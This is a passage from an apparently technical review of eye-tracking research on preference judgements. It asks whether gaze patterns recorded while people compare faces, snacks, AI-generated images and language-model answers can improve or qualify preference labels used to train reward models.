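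With the time-outs included, the result falls to 54 per cent, which is still significantly above chance. A replication reported by Falandays and colleagues shows how large the selection effect can be. It used moral questions on which people were split about evenly, and non-moral questions on which they probably weren't:

| | Moral questions | Non-moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that timed out | 23.6% | 64.9% |
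| Chose the computer's answer, prompted trials | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| Chose the computer's answer, timed-out trials | 20.2% | 40.2% |
| Chose the computer's answer, all trials | 52.3% | 49.0% |

For the non-moral questions, the prompted trials alone suggest a large effect, but it disappears in the full data. For the moral questions, the apparent effect shrinks from almost 13 points to about 2 but remains statistically significant. Tavares and colleagues excluded 24 per cent of their trials for the same reason and report that this didn't change their results qualitatively.

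Including every trial doesn't show what caused the remaining effect. The computer waits for people to look at an answer, rather than making them look, and then asks for their choice. If people's eyes follow whichever answer they currently favour, a well-timed prompt will come while they favour the computer's answer, even if looking has no influence on them. The line experiment is less open to this objection, because showing one line first gave it some looking time that people hadn't chosen to give it.

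Falandays and colleagues also describe a follow-up that avoids both problems. The two answers appeared and disappeared in a pattern that imitated an earlier participant's gaze, so a person's own leanings couldn't affect the timing, and the researchers didn't have to exclude any trials. On moral questions, people chose the same answer as the earlier participant 53 per cent of the time. On questions that pitted self-interest against helping others, the display had no effect. Choosing between short written answers is closer to a rater's task than choosing between faces or lines. The best evidence that gaze influences such choices is a 3-point shift on one type of question.

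### The same bias without liking

If a loop between looking and liking caused the cascade, the cascade should appear only in judgements of liking. Glaholt and Reingold tested this with photographs and found that when the question was perceptual, people also looked more at the option they would choose. They concluded that people direct their attention to whatever is most informative for the task.

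Onuma, Penwannakul and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, found the same with faces. Twenty-one students saw 30 pairs made from six photographs, and chose the face they preferred in one block and the rounder face in another. The researchers measured how long the students looked at each face before first looking away. For the face they looked at first, this time didn't depend significantly on whether they chose it. For the face they looked at second, it was about 17 per cent longer if they chose it. The size of this difference didn't vary significantly between the preference and roundness tasks.

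Onuma and colleagues explain that people can't compare the faces until they reach the second one. They keep looking at it if it seems better and return to the first if it doesn't. If so, some of the extra looking reflects a judgment made well before the key press. A rater who opens output B and finds it better than A might linger on it for the same reason.

Zylberberg and colleagues note that several studies have found people look more at the item they prefer when choosing what to keep, and more at the other item when choosing what to reject. This is hard to reconcile with a simple loop in which looking and liking reinforce each other. Gaze might still influence the choice by amplifying whatever evidence the question calls for. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, the study of confidence discussed earlier, explains the reversal this way. Zylberberg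 and colleagues think it more likely that people look at the option they have just selected, whatever their reason for selecting it.

### Looking after the mind is made up

Zylberberg and colleagues turned this idea into a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The decision follows ordinary drift diffusion with drift $\kappa(r_L - r_R)$, where $\kappa$ measures how clear the evidence is, and noise variance $1 + \gamma(r_L + r_R)$. When $\gamma$ is positive, the noise grows with the combined value of the options, so the model can explain why people choose faster between two snacks they love than between two they find mediocre, even when the difference in ratings is the same.

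The person has decided when the tally reaches a bound, but their hand takes some time to press the key, and their eyes take an average of 0.35 seconds to move to the chosen option. The eyes usually arrive before the key press and stay there until it happens, so the last fixation is on the chosen option. For example, someone who decides after 2.4 seconds might look at the chosen snack at 2.75 seconds and press the key at 3 seconds. Each person's gaze shifts abruptly, but the shifts happen at different times before the key press, so averaging over many trials produces the smooth rise of the gaze cascade.

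The researchers compared this model with the attentional one on two patterns in food-choice data. Under the attentional model, looking affects choice more when both options are valuable, so people should be more likely to choose the snack they looked at last when both snacks are appealing. In four datasets, the link between the last look and the choice either didn't change significantly with the snacks' combined value or weakened as that value rose.

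The other pattern concerns choices that contradict people's own ratings. Under the attentional model, someone who picks the snack they had rated lower probably does so because they spent a lot of time looking at it, while someone who picks the higher-rated snack doesn't need that extra looking. The chosen snack's lead in dwell time should therefore be larger when the choice contradicts the ratings than when it matches them. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in any of seven datasets from six studies (p > 0.13 in each).

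Their own model reproduced both results, along with the cascade and the tendency to choose the last item looked at, even though they had fitted it only to choices and response times. But the size of the gaze effects isn't a true prediction, because they set the eye delay to match it. The delay they needed is also rather long compared with that of monkeys trained to report simple judgements with their eyes, which take only about 0.1 seconds from decision to movement.

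If people are moving their eyes to something they have already chosen, the cascade should continue after the key press. It did for most participants, who spent a larger share of their looking time on the chosen snack in the 200 milliseconds after the key press than in the 200 milliseconds before it. The unchosen snack typically vanished at the key press, which would draw people's eyes to the other one. But people need roughly 200 milliseconds to plan and start an eye movement, so many of these shifts were probably already under way when it vanished.

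The model also has clear failures. It underestimates how well dwell time predicts choices. In trials with only two or three looks, people were also more likely to choose the first snack they looked at if that first look was longer. This is hard to explain as the result of a finished decision, since they then looked at the other snack. Combining the two models didn't solve the problem. The combination still predicted more extra looking for inconsistent choices. Noisy ratings may be partly responsible, because some choices that contradicted the ratings may have matched what people wanted at that moment.

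### Reading the choice from gaze

Whatever causes the link, gaze shortly before the response predicts the choice well. About 83 per cent of the time in the 2003 experiment, people chose the face they were looking at as they pressed the key.

Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, tried to do better on a later dataset from Shimojo's group. Each person had judged 60 pairs of computer-generated faces. For every pair, the researchers calculated five differences between the left and right faces:

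- looking time in the last 200 milliseconds
- total looking time
- the number of fixations
- how well visual interest lasted over time
- how often the eyes moved between regions such as the eyes, nose and mouth

The researchers trained five standard classifiers on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the remaining 144 choices. They then used combinatorial fusion, which averages the classifiers' scores or rankings in many combinations, keeps the five most dissimilar combinations and combines those again.

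The researchers measured precision at 70. Each model ranked the 144 test choices by how likely they were to belong to one of the two classes (presumably "chose the left face"), and the researchers counted how many of the top 70 belonged to it. Three of the single classifiers got 63 right, or 90 per cent. The best combination got 64 in the first round, and the best in the second got 65, or 92.9 per cent. If we treat the top 70 as predictions of one class and the rest as predictions of the other, accuracy over all 144 choices is 89.6 per cent for those three classifiers and 92.4 per cent for the best second-round combination.

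Fusion added only two correct choices among the top 70, and Wu and colleagues found the best combinations by comparing more than 150 of them on the same test set. With that many combinations, some would probably have beaten the single classifiers by luck. The number of test choices, 144, also isn't a multiple of 60, so the test set can't consist only of new people's complete sets of 60 choices. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on a new person.

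The first feature is the more serious limitation for preference data. If people look at their choice after deciding, their gaze in the last 200 milliseconds mostly shows which key they are about to press. A harder and more useful test would exclude the final second and predict the choice from earlier gaze.

### What each account means for a preference label

If looking shapes choice, the design of a rating screen can bias the labels. A layout that shifted choices by 3 percentage points would turn an even split into 53 to 47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that has the same effect as adding 0.12 to the favoured output's reward score. This is small but could matter for pairs close to a tie. Developers can cancel a bias towards one side by randomly swapping which side each output appears on, without eye tracking.

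Swapping positions doesn't help if something in the output attracts attention, because the bias moves with the output. In *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues found in three food-choice experiments that how much an item stood out affected rapid choices more than people's preferences did. The bias was particularly large when people had no strong preference, and it increased with mental load. Bold headings or a bright image might have a similar effect on a hurried rater.

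In *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, 50 adults chose between foods that were either both visible throughout or each visible only while they looked at it. Where they looked biased their choices about half as much when both foods stayed visible. Showing two outputs side by side, rather than on separate tabs, may therefore reduce this bias. The benefit is probably smaller for long texts, since people can't read an answer with peripheral vision.

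If looking follows choice, late gaze only shows which output the rater has already chosen. In the bakery example, the rater's last two fixations were both on A and lasted 700 milliseconds in total. If the rater had already decided by then, only the earlier looking could have influenced the choice. Excluding those two fixations lowers the dwell-time ratio for A from 0.67 to 0.53. Under the attentional model's correction from the previous section, the chance that A is the better output then rises from 59 to 64 per cent, close to the 66 per cent for even looking. Most of the original correction would therefore have come from looking that couldn't have affected the choice.

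Late gaze can also make raters look more or less certain than they are. A rater who is slow to press the key spends longer looking at an output they have already chosen, which raises its dwell-time ratio regardless of how strongly they prefer it. Researchers who use gaze to measure preference strength should check that their results hold without the last second of the recording.

Even removing the last second of gaze data may not be enough for long answers. The people choosing snacks decided within a few seconds, and in the model, the decision comes only a fraction of a second before the key press. A rater might make up their mind after two sentences of output B and then read on for another 20 seconds out of diligence. Most of that later reading would remain in the data.

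## Gaze while people compare two AI-generated images

Images suit this research better than long answers because a person can take in most of an image within a few fixations and spend the rest of the time comparing. Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they chose between two AI-generated images side by side. They report that earlier studies connecting gaze to AI training either used synthetic gaze (eye movements predicted by a model) or recorded people reading answers one at a time. In their own experiment, gaze predicted choices mainly through the last fixation, and people switched between the images more when they were unsure.

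### The experiment

Thirty people, with an average age of 25, made 60 choices each, 1,800 in total. For each one, they saw a text prompt and two images that AI models had made from it, and pressed an arrow key to pick the image they preferred. They had no time limit and no instructions about what to look for. After each choice they rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The average choice took 11 seconds.

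The researchers used 150 pairs of images and showed each person a random 60, so about 12 people judged each pair. A hundred pairs came from public preference datasets. For the other 50, the researchers wrote long, detailed prompts about scenes from daily life and kept the best two images for each. They excluded images with severe flaws, so most choices depended on subtle differences.

The tracker's average error was 0.76 degrees. The researchers calculated 23 measures from each trial, including the dwell time, fixations and revisits for each image, the first and last fixation, and the number of gaze transitions.

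### Predicting the choice

The gaze cascade appeared much as it does with faces. People looked equally at the two images until about a second before the key press, then shifted towards the one they chose. By the key press, they were looking at it about 80 per cent of the time.

To measure how well gaze predicts choice, the researchers trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each group had been the test group. Random guessing would be right half the time.

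| Gaze measures used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All measures | 75.1% |
| Last fixation alone | 76% |
| All except the last fixation | 67.6% |

The last fixation alone predicted people's choices as well as all the gaze measures combined, while the first fixation did not predict them. As in choices between faces or between snacks, people may often have decided before their last look.

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 67.6 per cent as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. This seems doubtful, because dropping the last fixation as a separate measure doesn't remove late looking from the other measures. On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. In the last second, the chosen image's share of looking time rose from about 50 to 80 per cent, averaging roughly 65 per cent. That alone would produce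 a difference of 0.30 seconds if people looked only at the images during that second, or 0.12 seconds if they looked at them 40 per cent of the time, as they did over the whole trial. Late looking could therefore account for most or all of the difference in dwell time.

The other measures can reveal where the last fixation was. In the bakery example, the rater looked at A first and arrived at A three times and B twice. If the rater's gaze alternated between the two images, it must have ended on A. This inference can fail when a rater returns to the same image after checking the prompt, but a regression could still use these measures to help predict the last fixation. Leaving out the final second, as suggested earlier, would avoid both problems.

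### A large effect that says little about one choice

The average dwell times give the chosen image a dwell-time ratio of 2.30 / 4.43, or about 0.52. Yet the reported effect size is large (Cohen's $d$ = 0.99). Cohen's $d$ expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, which here measures variation between people's averages rather than between single choices.

For each of the 30 people, the researchers averaged dwell times over 60 trials and subtracted the average for the unchosen images from the average for the chosen ones. The mean difference was 0.17 seconds. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the differences gives a $d$ of 0.99, so the standard deviation was also about 0.17 seconds. If the differences are normally distributed, about five in six people looked longer on average at the images they chose.

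Averaging over 60 trials reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7. If all the variation between people's averages came from random variation between trials, the lead in a single trial would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 seconds. A typical lead of 0.17 seconds would then be 0.13 standard deviations, and the chosen image would get the longer dwell time in about 55 per cent of trials. The true percentage may be somewhat higher, because people probably differ in how much longer they look at what they choose.

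The chosen image also received more fixations (10.7 against 9.7, $d$ = 1.16) and more revisits (3.3 against 2.9, $d$ = 1.77). These differences are consistent across people, but too small for us to infer much about any one label.

A ratio of 0.52 also leaves little for the attentional model to correct. In the earlier example with outputs worth 4 and 5, the chance that the chosen output is the better one would be 65 per cent at this ratio, compared with 66 per cent if people looked at both outputs equally. Looking was much more lopsided than average in some trials, and the correction would matter only for those.

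### Switching and confidence

For a developer who already has the label, a measure of the person's doubt is more useful. On average, people rated 28 of their 60 choices as high confidence, 22 as medium and 10 as low. The researchers combined low and medium into one "uncertain" category and tried to distinguish these trials from the high-confidence ones. They excluded one person who reported high confidence in 59 of 60 trials. Always answering "uncertain" would be right for 55 per cent of the remaining 1,740 trials.

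| Predictor | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gaze transitions | 66.1% | 0.70 |
| All gaze measures | 62.4% | 0.67 |
| Response time | 58.1% | 0.66 |
| Always "uncertain" | 55.0% | 0.50 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a predictor ranks a random high-confidence trial above a random uncertain one. Transitions beat response time by 4 points on AUC, compared with 8 points on accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the model's cutoff between the two categories, and the cutoff for response time probably worked poorly for new people. If the scores in each category followed normal distributions with the same spread, AUCs of 0.70 and 0.66 would allow accuracies of about 65 and 62 per cent. The paper doesn't report whether the difference between the two AUCs is statistically significant.

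People make more transitions in longer trials, so the researchers also compared transitions per second. The rate was 0.38 in low-confidence trials, 0.34 in medium-confidence trials and 0.31 in high-confidence trials. The low-confidence rate was significantly higher than the other two. At these rates, an 11-second trial would have 4.2 transitions at low confidence and 3.4 at high confidence, a difference of less than one.

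The cascade didn't differ significantly with confidence. It rose somewhat more slowly in low-confidence trials and peaked at 78 per cent, compared with 82 to 84 per cent in the others. Only 24 people gave enough low-confidence ratings for this comparison, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

### Whether switching adds information

One of the three controls described at the start of this report is satisfied automatically here. The number of transitions between two images is the same whichever one wins, so it can't predict confidence by encoding the label.

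Response time is a harder problem, because dividing transitions by seconds doesn't fully remove its influence. People's behavior changes during a trial. Their eyes rested on the images for only 4.4 of the 11 seconds, and they presumably spent much of the rest reading the prompt. Suppose everyone reads for 4 seconds and then switches between the images once every 2 seconds until they answer. An 8-second trial would have 0.25 transitions per second and a 16-second trial 0.38, even though people compare the images in the same way in both. If doubt only makes people take longer, low-confidence trials would still show a higher rate. The analysis therefore still needs a model that includes both transitions and response time as predictors.

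The images may also explain part of the link, since two very similar ones could make almost everyone switch more and feel less sure. The analysis of transition rates accounted for differences between people but not between pairs of images. About 12 people saw each pair, so the researchers could check whether those who switched more were less confident than others who saw the same pair.

Evidence from simpler choices suggests that some of the link would survive. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, which controlled for response time and the difference in value, the link held whether people were choosing the item they liked more or the one they disliked more ($z$ = −2.6 when choosing the disliked item). *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making* reports that less confident people switched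 their gaze more often between the places where the options had been, even after the options had disappeared from the screen. The switching therefore seems to accompany deliberation itself.

More switching went with lower confidence before the decision but with higher confidence after it. If a rater decides well before pressing the key, the two patterns may therefore partly cancel out in the gaze record.

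### Confidence and reliability

Even if switching does measure confidence, a developer could instead ask raters to report their confidence with one more key press, as this experiment did. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that self-reports may not capture everything about how people decide, but self-reported confidence is the only measure of certainty they use to evaluate gaze. Nobody judged the same pair twice, and the researchers don't report whether gaze is related to agreement among raters. They could test this with their existing data, because about 12 people judged each pair and the 100 pairs from public datasets came with earlier human labels.

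*Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* (Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2017), a study of ordinary choices, found that people were more likely to change their minds when a choice was repeated if they had reported low confidence in it. High-confidence choices were also more consistent, with fewer cases of someone preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Gaze tracked uncertainty but had no direct effect on changes of mind. This suggests that gaze might help a developer who hasn't asked about confidence, but add little for one who has.

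People's confidence in a choice is an imperfect guide to its reliability. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, had 33 people rate foods twice and then choose between pairs of them. When a person's first and second ratings of the foods in a pair differed more, their choice was less likely to match their average ratings, but they reported no less confidence. People were also more confident when both foods were appealing, but their choices were no more consistent. A rater comparing two beautiful images might also feel sure of a choice they would reverse the next day, and even a gaze measure that predicted confidence perfectly would wrongly mark that choice as reliable.

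Brus and colleagues also found that the attentional discount $\theta$ varies between choices. In confident choices, people gave nearly full weight to the food they weren't looking at, but in uncertain choices they gave it very little. Brus and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from Folke and colleagues. If raters of AI images behave this way, correcting every label with the same $\theta$ would change confident choices too much and uncertain ones too little.

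Papadopoulos and colleagues write that training a reward model on gaze alone "may be premature", because gaze predicts choices only modestly and the cascade starts just one second before the person answers anyway. They see more promise in using transitions to judge how much to trust a label.

### Comparing two equally good solutions

*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) examined another kind of machine output and found no link between gaze and the features that drove people's preferences. People compared pairs of equally optimal solutions to a packing problem, in which a computer fits items of different sizes into bins. They saw the two solutions side by side and said which was easier to understand, answering "definitely" or "slightly" left or right. They had no time limit, and a webcam recorded their gaze.

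The researchers measured three kinds of complexity:

- how far a solution departed from the simple rule of filling the largest bins first with the largest items
- how complicated the contents of each bin were
- how disordered the bins and items looked on the screen

People preferred the simpler solution on all three. Making one solution more complex by one standard deviation lowered its chance of being chosen by 6 to 9 percentage points.

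The researchers had predicted that people would look longer at the more complex solution. In an exploratory study (69 people with usable gaze data and 1,574 comparisons), differences in complexity had no reliable effect on how people divided their gaze. A preregistered study with new participants (70 people and 1,600 comparisons) gave the same result. In both studies, people looked slightly more at the left side, regardless of what was there.

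Pegler and colleagues tested whether gaze was related to complexity, not to choice, so their results don't show that gaze was unrelated to preference. Complexity might also have had two opposite effects on gaze, since people may need longer to understand a complicated solution but may look more at the simpler one because they are about to choose it.

The study was also too small to detect an effect on gaze that worked only through preference. Gaze bias is the time spent looking at the right option minus the time spent looking at the left, divided by the total. The dwell times for AI images imply a gaze bias of about 0.04 towards the chosen image. If the packing solutions produced the same bias, a 9-percentage-point change in the probability of choosing one would shift average gaze bias by about 0.007. Gaze bias had a standard deviation of 0.47 between trials, so even 1,600 comparisons leave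 a standard error of about 0.012, larger than this expected shift. Imprecise webcam tracking probably accounts for some of the variation.

Since people could answer "definitely" or "slightly", the same data could show whether gaze predicts the strength of a preference. The paper doesn't report that analysis.

### Spotting generated images and judging video

Other studies have tracked people's eyes as they looked at generated images and video, but to answer different questions. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025), engineering students saw a real image next to one made by the image generator Midjourney and had to pick out the generated one as quickly as possible. The researchers used data from 241 students and recorded which image they looked at first.

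Most first looks went to the left, but appearance also mattered. When the generated image showed a futuristic car or building and the real one was ordinary, the generated image got the first look in 88 per cent of trials if it was on the left and 25 per cent if it was on the right. When the generated image was ordinary and the real one was futuristic, the figures were 78 and 18 per cent. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the futuristic images may have stood out because they tended to have more contrast and texture. The influence of position and appearance may be why the first look did not predict preference in the experiment with 150 pairs.

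Research on generated video has concentrated on whether it looks real. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) examines the gaze of 40 people during ordinary viewing and while they tried to identify generated clips. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) uses gaze to predict people's judgements of realism, based on 4,286 recordings from 90 people watching 438 generated videos. People's eyes explored more of a video when it looked realistic; otherwise, they settled early and kept returning to the same places.

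A model that used only gaze predicted perceived realism with 71.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.4 per cent for an automated evaluator that used only the video. This comparison is close to the control for outputs that the image study lacks, though it concerns realism rather than preference. Gaze contained information that this evaluator did not capture, but a better evaluator might detect the same flaws from the video alone.

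## Gaze while people read and judge language model answers in the laboratory

Unlike an image, an answer has to be read word by word, and the time this takes depends on the answer's length, the difficulty of its words and the page layout, as well as on whether the reader likes it. Two laboratory datasets, OASST-ETC and GREAT, contain eye-tracking recordings of people reading and judging pairs of language model answers. Reading measures differ between preferred and rejected answers in both datasets, but in opposite directions. Most of these differences could come from the texts themselves.

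### How researchers measure reading

For reading studies, researchers draw a separate area of interest around each word. Suppose a rater reaches the name "The Northern Loaf" in the bakery example. Their eyes skip "The", rest on "Northern" for 220 milliseconds, move to "Loaf" for 240 and return to "Northern" for 180. (These figures are invented.)

| Word | First fixation duration (ms) | Total reading time (ms) | Number of fixations |
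|---|---|---|---|
| The | none | 0 | 0 |
| Northern | 220 | 400 | 2 |
| Loaf | 240 | 240 | 1 |

First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word. Total reading time is the combined length of all fixations on that word, including those made on later returns. The jump from "Loaf" back to "Northern" is a regression, or backward eye movement.

The average time per word depends on whether the researcher counts skipped words. The rater spent 640 milliseconds on the three-word name but fixated only two of the words, so the average is 213 milliseconds with the skipped word and 320 without it.

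People spend longer on words that are long, rare or hard to predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

*EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024) contains the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading texts by three language models, along with the length, frequency and surprisal of every word. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, and can be calculated from the probability a language model gives it. A word with a one-in-two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a one-in-eight chance has 3 bits. The readers didn't choose between texts, so the recordings can't show how gaze reflects preference. They could show how long people normally spend on a given word when they aren't choosing, which a preference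 study needs as a baseline.

### OASST-ETC

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used 360 prompts from OASST1, a public dataset in which volunteers had ranked several answers to each prompt. For each prompt, they took the two answers furthest apart in the ranking. They divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three of their 24 readers. Each reader judged the answers to 30 prompts and could skip the other 15 if they didn't know enough about the subject. Readers saw the two answers one after the other, and the answers averaged 58 words each.

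The eye tracker recorded gaze position 60 times a second. Matching these positions to words was difficult because recorded gaze tends to drift up or down during a session, which can make a fixation appear to fall on the wrong line. When a fixation seemed to land to the right of the previous one but on a different line, the researchers moved it to the previous fixation's line. This rule suits steady forward reading, but it probably misplaced some real backward eye movements, because a reader who glances from the start of one line to the end of the line above makes the same movement.

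The researchers averaged each measure over the people who had read an answer, then compared the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. They did the same with synthetic gaze. The table gives the differences as Cohen's $d$. A negative value means the measure was higher for the rejected answer.

| Measure, per word | Readers, all 326 pairs | Readers, 107 "unanimous" pairs | Synthetic, all pairs | Synthetic, "unanimous" pairs |
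|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| First fixation duration | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Number of fixations | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People therefore spent slightly longer on each word of the rejected answers. In the image study, $d$ described differences between people's averages over 60 trials, but here it describes differences between the two answers in each pair, so it is more informative about a single comparison. If these differences follow a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.20 means that the rejected answer had the longer reading time per word in slightly under six in ten pairs.

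"Unanimous" probably means that all three readers judged the pair, not that they all preferred the same answer. A caption in the paper's appendix describes the subset that way, and the count fits. If three people each judge 30 of 45 prompts at random, all three will judge $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 per cent, of them on average. That is 107 of the 360 prompts, which matches the number in the subset. If so, averaging over more readers would explain the larger differences for these pairs, because it reduces random variation. I expect that alone to raise a $d$ of 0.20 to as much as 0.25.

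 The two results are best read as one finding, measured a little more precisely the second time.

### Whose preference the labels record

The preferred and rejected labels in this comparison came from OASST1, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept these labels because developers would use them in training. They also recorded their readers' own choices, which matched the original labels only 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 42 to 70 per cent across the eight groups.

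Readers rejected the same answer as the dataset in 58 per cent of cases, so the differences in reading time are unlikely to reflect the readers' own preferences. If reading time depended only on those preferences, the 42 per cent of cases in which readers chose the dataset's rejected answer would cancel out most of the effect, leaving 16 per cent of the true difference. The gap in reading time between the answers readers chose and those they rejected would then have to be about six times the gap measured using the dataset's labels.

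A more likely explanation is that the answers the volunteers had ranked low were slower for everyone to read, perhaps because they contained clumsy sentences or strange claims. If so, a reward model could learn this difference from the texts, without eye-tracking data.

The synthetic gaze partly supports this explanation. The model that generated it was trained on the gaze of people reading single sentences and predicted the measures for each answer from the words alone, so any difference in its predictions must come from the text. The synthetic difference was as large as the real one for first fixation duration, but smaller for total reading time and number of fixations. Readers may therefore have reacted to something the model did not capture, such as a contradiction between two sentences. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest instead that the model did worse because it was not trained on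 this kind of task. In either case, a better text model might predict the rest of the difference.

They also compared reading times with the attention weights inside language models, which determine how much a model draws on each word when it processes the others. In three reward models, the weights matched human reading times more closely when the model received the prompt along with the answer, as the readers had. The match was closer for preferred answers in some models and for rejected answers in others, so the closeness of the match isn't a consistent sign of preference.

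### GREAT

*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GREAT, a dataset of eye movements from 38 students, none of them native English speakers. Each student read 15 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a public collection of model answers with other people's preference labels. The answers averaged 65 words and contained no mathematics or code. The students read the two answers one after the other, then saw both together and rated their preference on a five-point scale. The researchers removed 83 unusable pairs, leaving 487.

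The gaze measures come from the reading stage, before the students gave their ratings. This largely avoids the problem in the face, snack and image experiments, where people's eyes moved to the option they were about to select. Once the researchers merged strong and weak preferences, the students' ratings matched the MT-Bench labels 80 per cent of the time, far more often than in OASST-ETC.

The researchers used regressions to predict the MT-Bench label from one measure at a time. The last column shows how the predicted probability of a winning label changes from the lowest to the highest values of each measure.

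| Measure | Link with a winning label | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time per pixel | positive | 7% to 74% |
| Number of backward eye movements | positive | 28% to 79% |
| Total fixation time | negative | 68% to 30% |
| Total surprisal of the text | positive | 10% to 98% |

The result for dwell time per pixel contradicts the paper's first hypothesis. He and colleagues predicted that a lower value, meaning faster reading, would go with higher quality, but higher values went with higher quality (coefficient +0.885). They nevertheless write that the finding supports the hypothesis, and explain that longer looking shows greater engagement. For total fixation time they give the opposite explanation, that longer looking shows greater effort and therefore lower quality. Both explanations are plausible, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the result can explain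 either a positive or a negative coefficient.

The meaning of dwell time per pixel is also unclear. It averages 1.9 milliseconds, and the average reading took about 21 seconds, which implies roughly 11,000 pixels. The screen has 3.7 million, so the researchers can't have divided by its area. They may have divided by the length of the lines of text, which would make the measure close to reading time per word, or by the distance the eyes travelled, in which case a high value could just mean that the eyes made short jumps.

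Total surprisal has a similar problem. It is a sum over all the words in a text, so a longer answer will usually have a higher total even if none of its words is surprising. He and colleagues take the positive link to mean that readers favour novel or informative content, but it may only mean that longer answers won more often, since none of their regressions includes text length.

The p-values are also too low. The students produced about 970 readings of only a few dozen texts, and each text has the same MT-Bench label whoever reads it. The regressions account for differences between students and between the models that wrote the answers, but not between individual texts, so they treat a dozen readings of one answer as a dozen independent pieces of evidence about its label.

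The results were more modest on held-out data, where total surprisal alone explained 9.2 per cent of the variation in the labels and adding the three gaze measures raised this to 12.5 per cent. Because the labels came from other people, the extra 3.3 points can only reflect properties of the texts that affect how people read them. Surprisal is a very limited summary of a text, and a stronger text model might have captured the same properties.

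### Predicting the reader's own rating

He and colleagues came closer to testing gaze as a signal of preference when they trained a small reward model to predict the students' own ratings. Its inputs were a language model's internal representation of each answer, compressed to 256 numbers, and the total surprisal. They trained the reward model on these inputs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained it again with the gaze measures included.

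On pairs where the student expressed a strong preference, the model without gaze picked the favoured answer 60.1 per cent of the time. Adding dwell time per pixel and total fixation time raised this to 63.9 per cent (p = 0.046). Strong preferences made up about 30 per cent of the data, or some 146 pairs, so the improvement is five or six more correct predictions. The researchers tried four combinations of gaze measures, with p-values from 0.039 to 0.102. None is below 0.0125, the threshold under a strict correction for four comparisons.

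When the training data included all the pairs, even ties and weak preferences, the best combination of measures raised overall accuracy from 50.5 to 51.7 per cent. Accuracy on strong preferences rose from 62.2 to 65.4 per cent (p = 0.011), a somewhat more convincing gain. But with a different training objective, two of the four combinations made predictions of strong preferences worse. One of these, the pair of measures that had done best in the main test, lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 62.0 per cent.

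The starting point of 60 per cent is also low. MT-Bench labels, given by other people who knew nothing about these students, matched the students' ratings 80 per cent of the time. A good text model should therefore predict far more of the ratings than this small network did. The gaze measures may have helped only by supplying information about the texts that the network had failed to learn.

Even a reliable gain would have limited use, because the model takes gaze measures as input. Someone would have to read each new answer in front of an eye tracker before the model could score it, and that person could simply state a preference. Training reward models on synthetic gaze avoids this requirement but loses any information that comes from the individual reader.

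### Why the signs conflict

Total dwell time and dwell time per word can easily point in opposite directions. In this invented example, a rater chooses the longer of two answers:

| | Words | Seconds per word | Total dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 70 | 0.50 | 35 s |
| Rejected answer | 45 | 0.56 | about 25 s |

Dwell-time ratio and time per word both describe the same reading accurately, but neither shows which answer the rater liked. The chosen answer has a dwell-time ratio of 0.58, which looks like a sign of preference, while the rejected answer has the longer time per word, which could also look like a sign of interest.

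OASST-ETC appears to fit this example. The preferred answers contained more words, and people spent less time on each word. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which tracked mouse movements instead of gaze, also reports that preferred answers were longer, averaging 142 words compared with 130 for the others.

The difference in time per word could be an effect of length. Suppose a rater with no preference reads the first 40 words of any answer at 0.60 seconds a word and the rest at 0.40. They would average 0.58 seconds a word on a 45-word answer and 0.51 on a 70-word answer, which is almost the same gap as in the table. Raters probably do speed up, since *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of gaze and mouse movements, found that people pay more attention to the early part of an answer. Dividing dwell time by the number of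 words therefore doesn't remove the influence of length.

Skipped words can reverse the sign again. If the rater still spends 0.56 seconds on each word they read but stops after 30 of the rejected answer's 45 words, they spend 16.8 seconds on it. Averaged over all 45 words, that is 0.37 seconds per word, less than the 0.50 for the chosen answer. De Langis and colleagues found that people did skip more words in rejected answers.

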